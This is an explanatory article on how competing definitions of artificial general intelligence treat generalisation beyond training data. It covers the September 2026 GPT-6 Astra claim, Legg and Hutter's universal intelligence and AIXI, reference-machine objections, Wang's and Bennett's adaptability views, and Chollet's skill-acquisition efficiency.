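# General intelligence and generalisation beyond the training data in definitions of AGI

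## What the training distribution, generalisation and AGI mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with abilities about as broad as a person's, unlike a system built for one job such as playing chess. Researchers have never agreed on what would count as AGI, and the disagreement made the news in September 2026, when OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that makes the games, praised the result in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* but declined to call the model AGI. A week later, the AGI Society's *Evaluating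 Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that Brockman had named no definition or test.

Much of the disagreement over how to define AGI concerns how a system's abilities relate to the data it was trained on.

### Training data and new cases

Suppose an engineer trains a model to add two numbers of up to five digits. There are 100,000 such numbers, from 0 to 99,999, which make ten billion ordered pairs. The engineer draws a million pairs at random, attaches the correct sums, and adjusts the model until its answers match. Those million pairs, with their sums, are the training data. The training distribution is the range of inputs and tasks that the training data came from, together with their frequencies.

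How often each kind of number appears matters as much as the range. If the engineer picks each number evenly between 0 and 99,999, nine numbers in ten have five digits, and only 100 of the ten billion possible pairs consist of two single digits. A million draws will almost certainly miss all of them, so problems like 3 + 4 are much rarer in this model's training than problems like 48,213 + 90,577. If the engineer instead picked each number's length first, with one to five digits equally likely, and then its digits, one pair in 25 would consist of two single digits. Researchers call inputs or tasks out-of-distribution (OOD) when they are absent from the training distribution or very rare in it. Under the even draw, 3 + 4 is OOD even though it lies within the range.

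Generalisation is success on cases that were not in the training data. A model that had only stored its million pairs could answer at most 0.01% of the ten billion, so a high score on fresh pairs shows generalisation to new cases of the same sort. Statistical theory covers this kind of generalisation best. Let P be the training distribution, f the model and ℓ a penalty on wrong answers. Training lowers the average penalty on the sampled pairs, whereas the engineer wants a low expected penalty on a fresh draw, E[ℓ(f(x), y)] with (x, y) drawn from P. Learning theory gives conditions under which a low average penalty on the sample implies a low expected penalty on fresh draws. These guarantees assume that the fresh cases also come from P. If they come from another distribution Q, the model may still do well, but the standard guarantees no longer apply.

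Testing on longer numbers breaks that assumption. The engineer can test what researchers call length generalisation by asking the model to add two seven-digit numbers. Adding column by column and carrying works at any length, so a model that had learned this procedure, and could apply it to longer inputs, would pass. A model that had learned a method tied to five fixed positions would fail, and the engineer could not have predicted this from its perfect score on five-digit numbers.

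Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of known parts. If the engineer had removed every pair with a 7 in the hundreds place but left the sevens everywhere else, the sum 41,726 + 10,052 would test this ability. Its length and digits would be familiar from training, but a 7 in the hundreds place would be new.

A new task goes further and changes the rule itself. In base eight, 7 + 5 is written 14, not 12. Statisticians call this concept shift, because the correct answer to the same input has changed. Longer sums and withheld sevens are examples of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct answer to any given input stays the same. No system could answer correctly in base eight without some indication that the base had changed. A fair test of a new task therefore has to provide instructions, examples or a chance to experiment, and the system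 has to learn from them during the test.

Anyone can check whether a test case for the adder falls inside or outside the training distribution, but this is much harder for a model trained on a large part of the internet. The model's training data may contain test items, which researchers call contamination, without anyone noticing.

### How a language model learns and answers

The systems now in dispute are mostly built on large language models, which acquire their abilities in stages. In pretraining, a program feeds the network enormous amounts of text and adjusts its weights, the numerical settings inside it, so that it gives a higher probability to the word (strictly, the word fragment) that comes next. Training lowers the average of −log p(next word | words so far). George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president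 at Google, argues that next-word prediction is a special task because doing it well requires both grammar and considerable knowledge of the world.

Reinforcement learning usually follows pretraining. The model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and an update makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Brockman says that a better pretrained model learns faster from its own trial and error because it "needs to make fewer mistakes".

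A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but the model can still learn a task from examples or feedback in its input. This is called in-context learning. If a model is given four worked sums in base eight and then answers a fifth correctly, this suggests that it has worked out the rule, which it keeps only for that conversation. But it may instead have recognised a rule that appeared many times in its pretraining data, and a correct answer is consistent with either explanation.

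Test-time compute is the computation a model uses for reasoning or search while answering, rather than during training. Developers often let users adjust it, and ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. More effort per answer does not always cost more overall. With one set-up, the maximum-effort run cost about $26,000 and scored far higher than the low-effort run, which cost about $38,000.

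That set-up is a harness, the software around a model that passes it observations, keeps its notes or memory and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects, while its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, so a score reflects both the model and its harness. This is a general problem in testing AI agents, systems that act over many steps. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a leaderboard that responds to it by running nine benchmarks through one harness.

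Some formal definitions of intelligence use Kolmogorov complexity, a concept from the theory of computation. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length of the shortest program that produces it: K(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}, where U is a fixed universal computer and |p| is the length of program p in bits. The full table of ten billion five-digit sums fills about 22 gigabytes when stored entry by entry, but a program of a few lines can print it, so its complexity is tiny. A table of the same size filled with random numbers would almost certainly have no description much shorter than itself. Changing the computer U changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. No algorithm can compute K for every object, but the length of any program that prints x is an upper bound on K(x).

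How a learner generalises depends on which rule it learns, because many rules fit the same data. "Add the numbers" fits the engineer's million pairs, and so does "add the numbers if they have at most five digits, otherwise answer zero". A learner biased towards shorter programs would learn plain addition, and so would also get the seven-digit sums right.

### Three forms of brute-force scaling

Brute-force scaling means raising performance by adding parameters (weights), data, training tasks or search without changing the learning method. The phrase covers three activities that affect generalisation in different ways, though writers often treat them as one.

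The most familiar approach is to train a larger model on more data. For the adder, this means more weights and a hundred million pairs instead of one million, still of up to five digits. Errors on fresh five-digit sums should fall. Performance on seven digits may also improve if the larger model happens to find the general procedure, but this kind of training doesn't ensure that it will. According to Axios, OpenAI said that Astra came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation). In response to such plans, R&D World quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who objects that the scaling laws linking size to performance are "empirical observations", like Moore's law, and could stop holding.

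An engineer can also widen the coverage of the training tasks, for example by writing a program that generates sums of up to twenty digits in every base from two to sixteen, and training the adder on those too. Researchers call such machine-made examples synthetic data. For tasks that involve acting, engineers can widen coverage with training environments, which are simulated offices, games or software projects where a model practises by reinforcement learning. OpenAI mentions "targeted training for professional environments" among the ingredients of Astra's performance in office work. Wider coverage turns OOD tasks into in-distribution ones. A correct seven-digit sum is then little evidence of how the adder handles unfamiliar lengths, and testing that requires sums of at least twenty-one digits.

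In search at answer time, a system produces many candidate answers and keeps one that passes a check, without changing the training distribution. If each independent attempt is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A system that gets a seven-digit sum right only 5% of the time would therefore have about a 92% chance of producing the correct answer at least once in fifty attempts. Search helps only if there is some way to recognise the right answer and p is above zero. It can also be inefficient when every attempt uses up a move in the world. ARC Prize observes that brute-force approaches to its games still need substantially more actions than a person, whereas the strongest models generally play within the human range once they have worked out the mechanics.

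Laboratories combine these forms of scaling, so outsiders can seldom tell from a score which one produced it. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that OpenAI was not discussing Astra's internal details or architecture. A change in how a system learns, such as a method that lets its weights keep updating usefully after release, falls outside brute-force scaling.

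### The term AGI and the question behind it

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" is older than any of these systems. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security to describe systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and could serve in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. His description includes both acquiring knowledge and doing the work.

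The term spread by another route, as Ben Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. Around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so Goertzel asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's article only some years later. He preferred the new term to "strong AI", which Ray Kurzweil was using, because "strong AI" already had a meaning in philosophy and its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly rude to the builders of existing programs. He also liked the echo of the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. But he had a reservation about the word "General", since every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

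Musser writes that a small, unfashionable group of researchers worked under the name AGI at that time. The large laboratories later adopted the term. Legg co-founded DeepMind, and OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of outperforming humans at economically valuable work, a definition Arthur Goldstuck quotes in *AI is now superior to humans*. Meanwhile, many people came to use the term for superhuman ability. Agüera y Arcas objects that level of ability and generality are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and he considers the first large language models already general even though they were barely articulate. He bases this on what the models could do without being directly trained for it. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, looks instead at how the models acquired their abilities. He tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to take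 in the entire internet first.

Definitions of AGI differ on whether intelligence is what a system can do or how it comes to be able to do it. Brockman leans towards the first view. He told Stratechery that whether a system keeps its memories in its weights or on a scratchpad is a detail, provided that it operates as one would expect of a real AI, which for him includes learning from its users and adapting to them. ARC Prize defines AGI by the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", which makes the efficiency of learning part of the definition.

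The adder shows why the choice matters. A stored table of all ten billion sums and a model that worked out carrying from a thousand examples both score 100% on numbers of up to five digits. Someone who judges only by performance can still separate them by testing six-digit numbers, but the table's owner can add more entries after each such test until storage runs out. Judging by how the ability arose makes the longer numbers unnecessary, but it requires knowing what each system was given beforehand. ARC Prize's count of actions provides only part of that information, because it measures a system's experience inside the game and leaves out its training.

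## Intelligence as success across many environments

About five years after Shane Legg suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", he and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published a formula for intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). They looked for what definitions by psychologists and AI researchers had in common, and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned each part of that phrase into mathematics. An agent's score depends only on what it achieves, not on how it works inside. It would normally still have to learn to score well, because it does not know in advance which environment it is in.

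### Agents, environments and rewards

In each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game with two coins. In each round, the agent guesses how many heads will come up, observes how the coins land, and receives a reward of 1 if it guessed right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an agent that keeps count will notice and change its guess.

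Legg and Hutter use rewards because they wanted a measure that would also apply to animals and to machines without language. A trainer can't explain a trick to a dog, but can reward the dog for getting closer to it. They concede that a low score may mean either that the agent could not do the task or that it never found out what the task was.

Formally, an agent π gives a probability for each possible action, given the whole history of observations, rewards and actions so far. An environment μ gives a probability for each possible observation and reward, given the same history. The agent's value in an environment is the total reward it can expect there:

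V(π, μ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …] ≤ 1

The upper limit of 1 on total reward is a condition on the environments. Researchers more often keep such sums finite by discounting, which means multiplying a reward i steps ahead by γ^i for some γ below 1. But the choice of γ determines how far ahead an agent should plan. With γ = 0.95, the agent looks only about 20 steps ahead, and for any such horizon there are tasks that need a longer one. Capping the total reward avoids choosing a single γ for all environments.

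The measure covers every environment that meets this condition and whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. This includes random environments, since a program can calculate the odds of a coin toss without predicting the result. Legg and Hutter wanted this breadth because of cases like Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at the highest level. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers rewrote it.

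### Why simple environments weigh more

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same weight in a finite total. Legg and Hutter weight each one by its Kolmogorov complexity K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the environments. Every additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

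Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth is 58. IQ tests mark 10 as correct, which Legg and Hutter take as a sign that people already regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Their weighting rewards that preference on average, though the preference will sometimes lead an agent astray. They describe a game in which a player wins ten dollars each time he says "Yes", until the thirteenth round, when the questioner shoots him for it. A dim player who had missed the pattern might say "No" and survive, but Legg and Hutter would still call "Yes" the intelligent answer.

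An environment can be complex in this sense without being difficult. For example, it could produce intricate observations but give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. It would have little weight because of its complexity, but every agent would succeed in it.

Some readers accept the wide range of environments but reject the weighting. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments, but objects to Occam's razor as a justification for the formula. Some weighting is unavoidable, however, and Legg and Hutter point out that the no-free-lunch theorem does not apply to theirs, because it assumes that all problems count equally.

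To see how strong the weighting is, suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 5 and 10 bits. A specialist earns the full reward in the simplest and nothing in the others, while a generalist earns 0.8 in all three.

| Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Specialist's contribution | Generalist's reward | Generalist's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
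| 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.025 |
| 10 bits | 0.00098 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.00078 |
| Total | 0.282 | | 0.25 | | 0.226 |

The specialist scores higher, even though it fails in two of the three environments, because the simplest environment carries 89% of the total weight. A perfect reward in the 10-bit environment adds less than 0.001 to the score. An agent with equal rewards in all three environments would need more than about 0.886 in each to beat the specialist.

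The full sum could easily reverse this result. The specialist stays at 0.25 because it earns nothing in other environments, while the generalist can keep adding to its score. The generalist trails by only 0.024, so one more 5-bit environment in which it earns 0.8 would add 0.025 and put it ahead. There can be many environments of similar complexity, and eight 5-bit environments together weigh as much as one 2-bit environment. A specialist therefore scores higher only if its one environment outweighs everything a generalist can earn elsewhere.

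Legg and Hutter expect real specialist systems to rank below general learners, even simple ones. They compare Deep Blue with a basic learner that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation, takes the best one 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. This learner would play terrible chess, but they rank it above Deep Blue because it can exploit some regularity in a great many environments, simple and complex. A version that remembers two steps instead of one ranks higher still, because it can succeed where the reward comes from alternating between two actions. So does a version that plans two steps ahead, because it will give up a small reward now for a larger one on the next turn. These rankings come from reasoning about the formula, since nobody can calculate the scores. Legg and Hutter do not rank humans, but they note that much of the brain is specialised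 for human senses and wonder whether people might score no better than some learning algorithms.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter defined AIXI, the agent that maximises Υ, in 2000, before the measure existed. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis with a prior probability of 2^(−K). After each observation and reward, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted them well and lowers that of the others. It then calculates the expected total reward for each course of action across all possible futures, takes the first step of the best one, and repeats the process after the next observation.

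No computer can run AIXI, because K is not computable, but Hutter also described a limited version, AIXItl, which a computer could run in principle. Goertzel explains in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) that at every step AIXItl searches all programs up to length l and running time t for the shortest one that maximises expected reward. If l is only 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ programs to try. Goertzel regards practical AGI designs as doing something similar, but replacing the exhaustive search with shortcuts that work well in the environments their builders care about. AIXItl is an extreme form of brute-force search at answer time, which Legg and Hutter's definition does not rule out.

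### Turning the definition into a test

Legg and Hutter answer the objection that a measure nobody can compute is of little use by distinguishing a definition from a test. They compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind, which no finite set of checks can confirm. If they defined randomness as passing a particular set of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter would rather keep the ideal definition and improve the tests. The same argument applies to any proposal to define AGI by a fixed list of benchmarks.

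Legg and Hutter also suggested that a test might generate random programs, use each as an environment, and combine the agent's rewards according to the programs' lengths. To make complexity computable, the examiner could replace K with Leonid Levin's measure, which takes into account both a program's length and its running time. José Hernández-Orallo had already used Levin's measure for the C-Test, a set of letter sequences graded by complexity. One item of complexity 9 is a, d, g, j, where the next letter is m. One of complexity 12 is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, where the next letter is g because two sequences alternate. People have taken the C-Test with plausible results, but Legg and Hutter criticised it for requiring only prediction, since nothing the test-taker does changes what comes next.

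In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an interactive successor, the anytime universal intelligence test. According to the AGI Society, a program generates the environments, and the test is designed for agents of very different ability and speed. A fixed set of environments might be too hard for an ape and too easy for a strong machine, and the examiner may not know in advance which kind of subject is taking the test. An anytime test is meant to estimate the subject's level quickly, then refine the estimate for as long as the examiner lets it run. *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011), a Spanish student project that built part of the software, describes the aim as a single practical scale for apes, humans and machines. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) reports trials with AI algorithms and people.

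Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, described Υ as "only asymptotically computable" and built a test that approximates it. Anyone who builds such a test also has to choose a language for writing the environments, and that choice affects the scores. None of these tests has become a standard, and the AGI Society wrote in September 2026 that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

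### The choice of reference machine

K depends on the choice of universal computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Switching machines changes K by only a bounded number of bits, but Υ weights each environment by 2^−K, so a change of c bits multiplies or divides a weight by 2^c. Suppose that on another machine the complexities in the example were 10, 5 and 2 bits instead of 2, 5 and 10. The specialist's score would fall from 0.25 to 0.001 while the generalist's stayed at 0.226, so a shift of eight bits, the size of a single typed character, would reverse their ranking.

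Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that agents' rankings could change with the choice of machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how severe the effect could be and described their results as "entirely negative".

Leike and Hutter's main construction starts with any computable policy, such as doing nothing. They define an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. They then choose a reference machine that assigns this environment a high prior probability, say 99%, and call the result a dogmatic prior. While AIXI follows the policy, it never finds evidence against the threat, because the threatening environment and the normal one produce the same observations.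 AIXI calculates that any departure has an expected reward below 0.01, so it keeps following the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. If the policy predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong, AIXI will copy it and do worse than someone guessing at random.

Other results show that scores under Υ depend on the choice of reference machine. For any machine used in the measure, some version of AIXI built on another machine scores arbitrarily close to the minimum. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under some reference machine. If the agent has a finite lifetime, there is a machine under which all policies score the same. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also gives a prior under which AIXItl never acts.

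One reply is that these machines are contrived. Leike and Hutter agree, but it is hard to specify a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to do so by having universal machines simulate one another and looking for a stable distribution over them, but no such distribution exists. Another idea is to allow only machines that can imitate an ordinary computer, and be imitated by one, using a short translation program. This rule would still allow some rigged machines. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a machine rigged with a threshold of 0.01 needs only seven extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. In the other direction, the length of the translation program grows with the complexity of the favoured policy, and doing nothing is a very simple policy. The rule also requires someone to decide first which computer is ordinary.

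AIXI's behaviour is easier to repair than the measure. AIXI explores too little to correct a bad prior, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding exploration helps. In Thompson sampling, for instance, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. But an agent that explores this much will sometimes walk into traps it cannot leave. Exploration also doesn't fix the measure, whose weights still come from the reference machine.

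The reference machine has much the same role in Υ as the training distribution has for the engineer's adding model, since changing the machine changes which environments count as ordinary and which as exotic. Leike and Hutter's contrived machines show that the score depends on the choice of machine, though they don't prove that every reasonable choice gives a different ranking. Anyone claiming that one agent has more universal intelligence than another therefore needs to name the machine or argue that the ranking holds for all plausible machines.

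### Intelligence under limited knowledge and resources

Many researchers think a definition of intelligence should exclude agents with unlimited time and memory, such as AIXI. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, call Legg and Hutter's definition "not feasible", because no system with finite resources could do well across all computable environments. They also think the definition stresses ability at the expense of adaptability.

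Legg and Hutter had answered a version of this objection in 2007, calling resource limits in a definition "either superfluous, or wrong". The limits are superfluous if every real machine has them already. They are wrong if someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, because it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they had computation to spare. Legg and Hutter add that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. They want AI to be efficient, but treat efficiency as a separate quality. They can partly defend Υ on adaptability, since it counts reward from the first step. An agent that needs a thousand rounds to learn that a coin is biased loses reward that a quicker learner would have earned. But this covers only learning during the test, and Υ does not adjust for knowledge the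 agent had beforehand.

Pei Wang, by contrast, defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to one's environment when knowledge and resources are insufficient. He includes the shortage because it creates the need for intelligence. An agent that already knows the answer, or has time to try every possibility, can follow a fixed procedure. AIXI lacks knowledge of its environment but never runs short of computation, so it does not face the problem Wang has in mind.

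Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) illustrates the design implications of his definition. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) describes NARS as drawing conclusions from incomplete and uncertain evidence, working in real time, and revising what it knows as new information arrives. It treats none of its beliefs as a fixed axiom. Legg and Hutter include Wang's definition in their survey and apply to it the objection they raise against all definitions with resource limits. The disagreement is partly about purpose, since Legg and Hutter describe an upper limit against which to compare any agent, while Wang describes a problem that every real agent has to solve.

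Michael Timothy Bennett, a researcher at the Australian National University, starts from Wang's definition and treats intelligence as adaptability, which includes how little data and energy a system needs. He defines AGI as an "artificial scientist", a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such a system would have to set priorities, plan and run useful experiments, learn about cause and effect, and balance learning more against acting on what it already knows. In his view, today's large models fall short because they need too many examples. Novel cases are by definition those with few examples, so he expects systems that learn inefficiently to do badly on them.

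Bennett also extends the reference-machine objection. He argues that Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as a property of a program, but that a program acts only through some hardware, in some environment. The same control software could succeed in one robot body and fail in another, so claims about the software alone mean little. He applies this criticism to François Chollet's measure of skill-acquisition efficiency because it also uses Kolmogorov complexity. He wants a theory that treats software, body and environment as one system.

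### The weakest hypothesis and the shortest

This leads Bennett to reject AIXI's preference for short hypotheses. The length of a hypothesis depends on the language it is written in. He argues that how well it handles new cases depends on how much it rules out. He therefore proposes choosing the weakest hypothesis, meaning the one that rules out the least while still getting the known cases right.

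Bennett (2026), in *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom*, gives the exact definition and renames weakness "freedom". A system has a finite vocabulary of distinctions that its body can make, and a statement is a set of these that can hold together. The extension of a statement is the set of all statements that contain it, in other words every way of adding further commitments without dropping any. The freedom of a statement is the size of its extension:

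w(l) = |Ext(l)|

Suppose a model has to name a positive even number below ten, and any valid answer will do. One policy always answers 2, and another allows 2, 4, 6 or 8. Both are always correct, and the first is probably the shorter program, but the second leaves many more options open. By Bennett's formula, a policy that permits n answers in a given context has a freedom of 2^n − 1, the number of non-empty sets of answers to which someone could later narrow it. If there are several contexts, their figures are multiplied together. In this single context, the second policy has a freedom of 15 and the first has a freedom of 1. If a later task requires an even number above five, the second policy can be narrowed to 6 and 8, but the first has to be replaced.

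Bennett calls the observed task the child and the wider task that includes it the parent. Many policies fit the child, and his central claim is that the weakest of them is the most likely to fit the parent too. He agrees that simple hypotheses often generalise well. He argues that this is because a system with a limited vocabulary tends to reserve its simple expressions for weak, widely applicable constraints, so simplicity and generalisation occur together without one causing the other.

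Bennett tested the two preferences on binary arithmetic problems by comparing how often the shortest and the weakest hypotheses generalised. In his 2025 survey, he reports that choosing by weakness alone improved the generalisation rate by 110–500% over choosing by simplicity alone. He doesn't give the underlying rates there, so both methods may still have failed often. Binary arithmetic is also a small, exact domain in which a researcher can compare hypotheses directly.

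The 2026 paper applies the idea to neural networks. It uses Explorative Modeling, a training method in which a model produces K outputs for each example and learns only from the closest one, so that it isn't penalised for producing other valid answers. Across 144 training runs, Bennett found that a larger K raised the measured freedom or brought it to its maximum. He then selected models from pools of trained models, once by performance on validation data and once by freedom. The model selected by freedom did better on the wider task in 29 of 30 cases. However, selection by freedom used inputs from the wider task, though not their correct answers. Some of its advantage may therefore come from information about the test inputs, which would not be available for a truly unfamiliar task.

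Two questions remain about the theory. The first is whether weakness avoids depending on a language, since a different vocabulary gives a different count. Bennett answers that the body fixes the vocabulary, whereas a theorist picks a reference machine freely. This makes the choice less arbitrary for a given robot, but systems with different bodies still have no common scale. The second question is which tasks will come next. Bennett's 2026 proof assumes that the unseen demands are independent of one another, in which case keeping options open is an excellent policy. If the world is full of simple regularities, a short hypothesis can capture how unseen cases resemble seen ones, and Legg and Hutter's preference for short hypotheses becomes useful. The arithmetic results favour Bennett in one domain, but they don't show which assumption fits the world better.

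Goertzel's position lies between these views. Legg and Hutter quote his 2006 definition of intelligence, "achieving complex goals in complex environments", and consider it compatible with theirs, though their formula gives complex environments less weight. Goertzel puts more stress than they do on transfer, the ability to apply what a system has learned in one domain to another that its builders did not plan for. If learning chess made a program quicker at learning Go, that would be evidence of transfer, whereas learning each game from scratch would not. He does not consider human ability a natural threshold, and told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". After using GPT-6 Astra, he said that it did only what he could have done himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

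### An agent that arrives with its answers built in

These definitions differ most clearly on whether an agent with nothing left to learn is intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for human in conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter accept that if a table lets an agent succeed in a huge range of environments, the agent has a high Υ and is therefore intelligent by their measure, however absurdly inefficient it may be.

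Leike and Hutter prove that such a table can come as close as anyone likes to AIXI's score, which is the highest possible on this measure of intelligence. Their version of the measure discounts future rewards, so an agent that copies AIXI's first k actions loses very little, whatever it does afterwards. With a discount of 0.95 per step, copying 90 steps brings the agent within 0.01 of AIXI's score. Nobody could build this table in practice. Even if the environment could send only two different signals at each step, the table would need more than 10²⁷ entries, and there is no general method for working out what AIXI would do in each case.

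Under Wang's definition, the same agent shows no intelligence as long as its table contains the answers to the questions it is asked, because it has all the knowledge it needs and never adapts. To test its intelligence, an examiner would have to find a question that is missing from the table and see how the agent responds.

Bennett's criteria conflict when applied to a lookup table. He ranks one system as more adaptable than another if it completes all the same tasks and more, so a large enough table would rank very high. But he also counts the data and energy a system needs to adapt, and an artificial scientist has to run experiments to find answers it doesn't yet have. A table runs no experiments, so it would fail as an artificial scientist even if it contained the results of every experiment anyone had thought to include.

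In Goertzel's view, a table of chess moves shows no transfer because it doesn't help with Go. If the table also covered Go and every other domain, an examiner would have no new domain in which to test for transfer.

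## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills. Skill at any one task is the product of that process. The origin of a skill is therefore central to his definition. Legg and Hutter's measure counts only what an agent achieves, even if the agent looks up its answers in a table that someone else filled in.

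### How developers buy skill

A system may do well at a task because it learns well, because its developers built in the solution, or because they supplied enough training data to cover nearly every case. Chollet writes that unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited data lets developers "buy" any level of skill, and that this hides how well the system generalises.

His main example is chess. In 1973 the psychologist and computing pioneer Allen Newell listed the abilities people use to play it, including planning, memory and several kinds of learning. Many researchers expected that a machine would need the same general abilities to win. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 without them, and its builders learned how to build a chess machine but little about human thought. A strong human player must have learned chess, and someone who can learn chess can usually learn many other things. A program's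 skill at chess isn't evidence of the same ability to learn, because its builders may have supplied the skill themselves.

Chollet distinguishes intelligence, which is a process, from the programs it produces. Researchers who write a chess program use intelligence to write it, but the program is no more intelligent than the paper on which a mathematician writes a proof. Since the 1960s, programmers have beaten IQ tests in the same way, by working out how to solve a type of question and then coding the method. Some researchers complain that critics move the goalposts by saying, whenever a machine masters a task, that the task did not need thinking after all. Chollet replies that this complaint confuses the process with its product.

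It is harder to spot when a system's skill comes from the amount of training data rather than an ability to generalise, because the system does learn. For example, a program could store every situation it meets in a video game along with a good move, and in a new situation copy the move from the most similar one in its memory. With enough data, it could master any game for which developers can generate unlimited examples. But its ability to generalise would never change, because that depends only on how it judges similarity. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players, but within days of its public release, weaker players had found ways to beat it reliably. It had also been trained on only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

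Chollet does not object to using built-in knowledge or large amounts of training data to produce skill when skill at a task is the only goal, as with a chess-playing machine. He objects to it for systems that must handle situations their makers did not plan for. For these systems, the approach can also require an impractical amount of data. He cites work on self-driving cars in which 30 million training situations were not enough for a model to learn to drive by imitation.

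### Four degrees of generalisation

Chollet distinguishes four degrees of generalisation. A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible position shows no generalisation, because no position can be new to it. The same is true of a sorting algorithm that has been proved correct. By this standard, a hand-written routine for column addition does not generalise to seven-digit sums, although it gets all of them right.

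Local generalisation, or robustness, is success on new cases from a known distribution after training on many examples from it. An image classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs has it, and so does the engineer's adding model when it answers new five-digit sums. Broad generalisation, or flexibility, is success across a category of related tasks, including in situations that the system's creators could not have foreseen. A household robot would show it by making a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

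Extreme generalisation is the ability to handle entirely new tasks, across a wide range of domains, that share only abstract features with anything the system has encountered before. In 2019, the only examples Chollet knew of were humans and possibly some other animals. He calls this ability "generality" when the domains span the range of human experience. He mentions a fifth degree, universality, which would cover every task that anyone could tackle in our universe, but he does not think AI researchers should aim for it.

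In the same paper he compared the deep learning systems of the time to the program that copies moves from similar situations, and placed them at the local level, though he accepted that later methods might go further. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on its set of puzzle games, says recent reasoning models can adapt to tasks further from their training distribution but still need extensive knowledge of the domain.

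These degrees do not specify to whom a task must be new. Chollet calls generalisation system-centric if the system itself has not met the situation before, and developer-aware if its developers have not met it either. Suppose the engineer learns that a test will include seven-digit sums and gives the model a hand-written rule for carrying digits, but trains it only on five-digit sums. If the model passes the test, its generalisation is system-centric because it had never seen a seven-digit sum, but not developer-aware, because the engineer had prepared for them.

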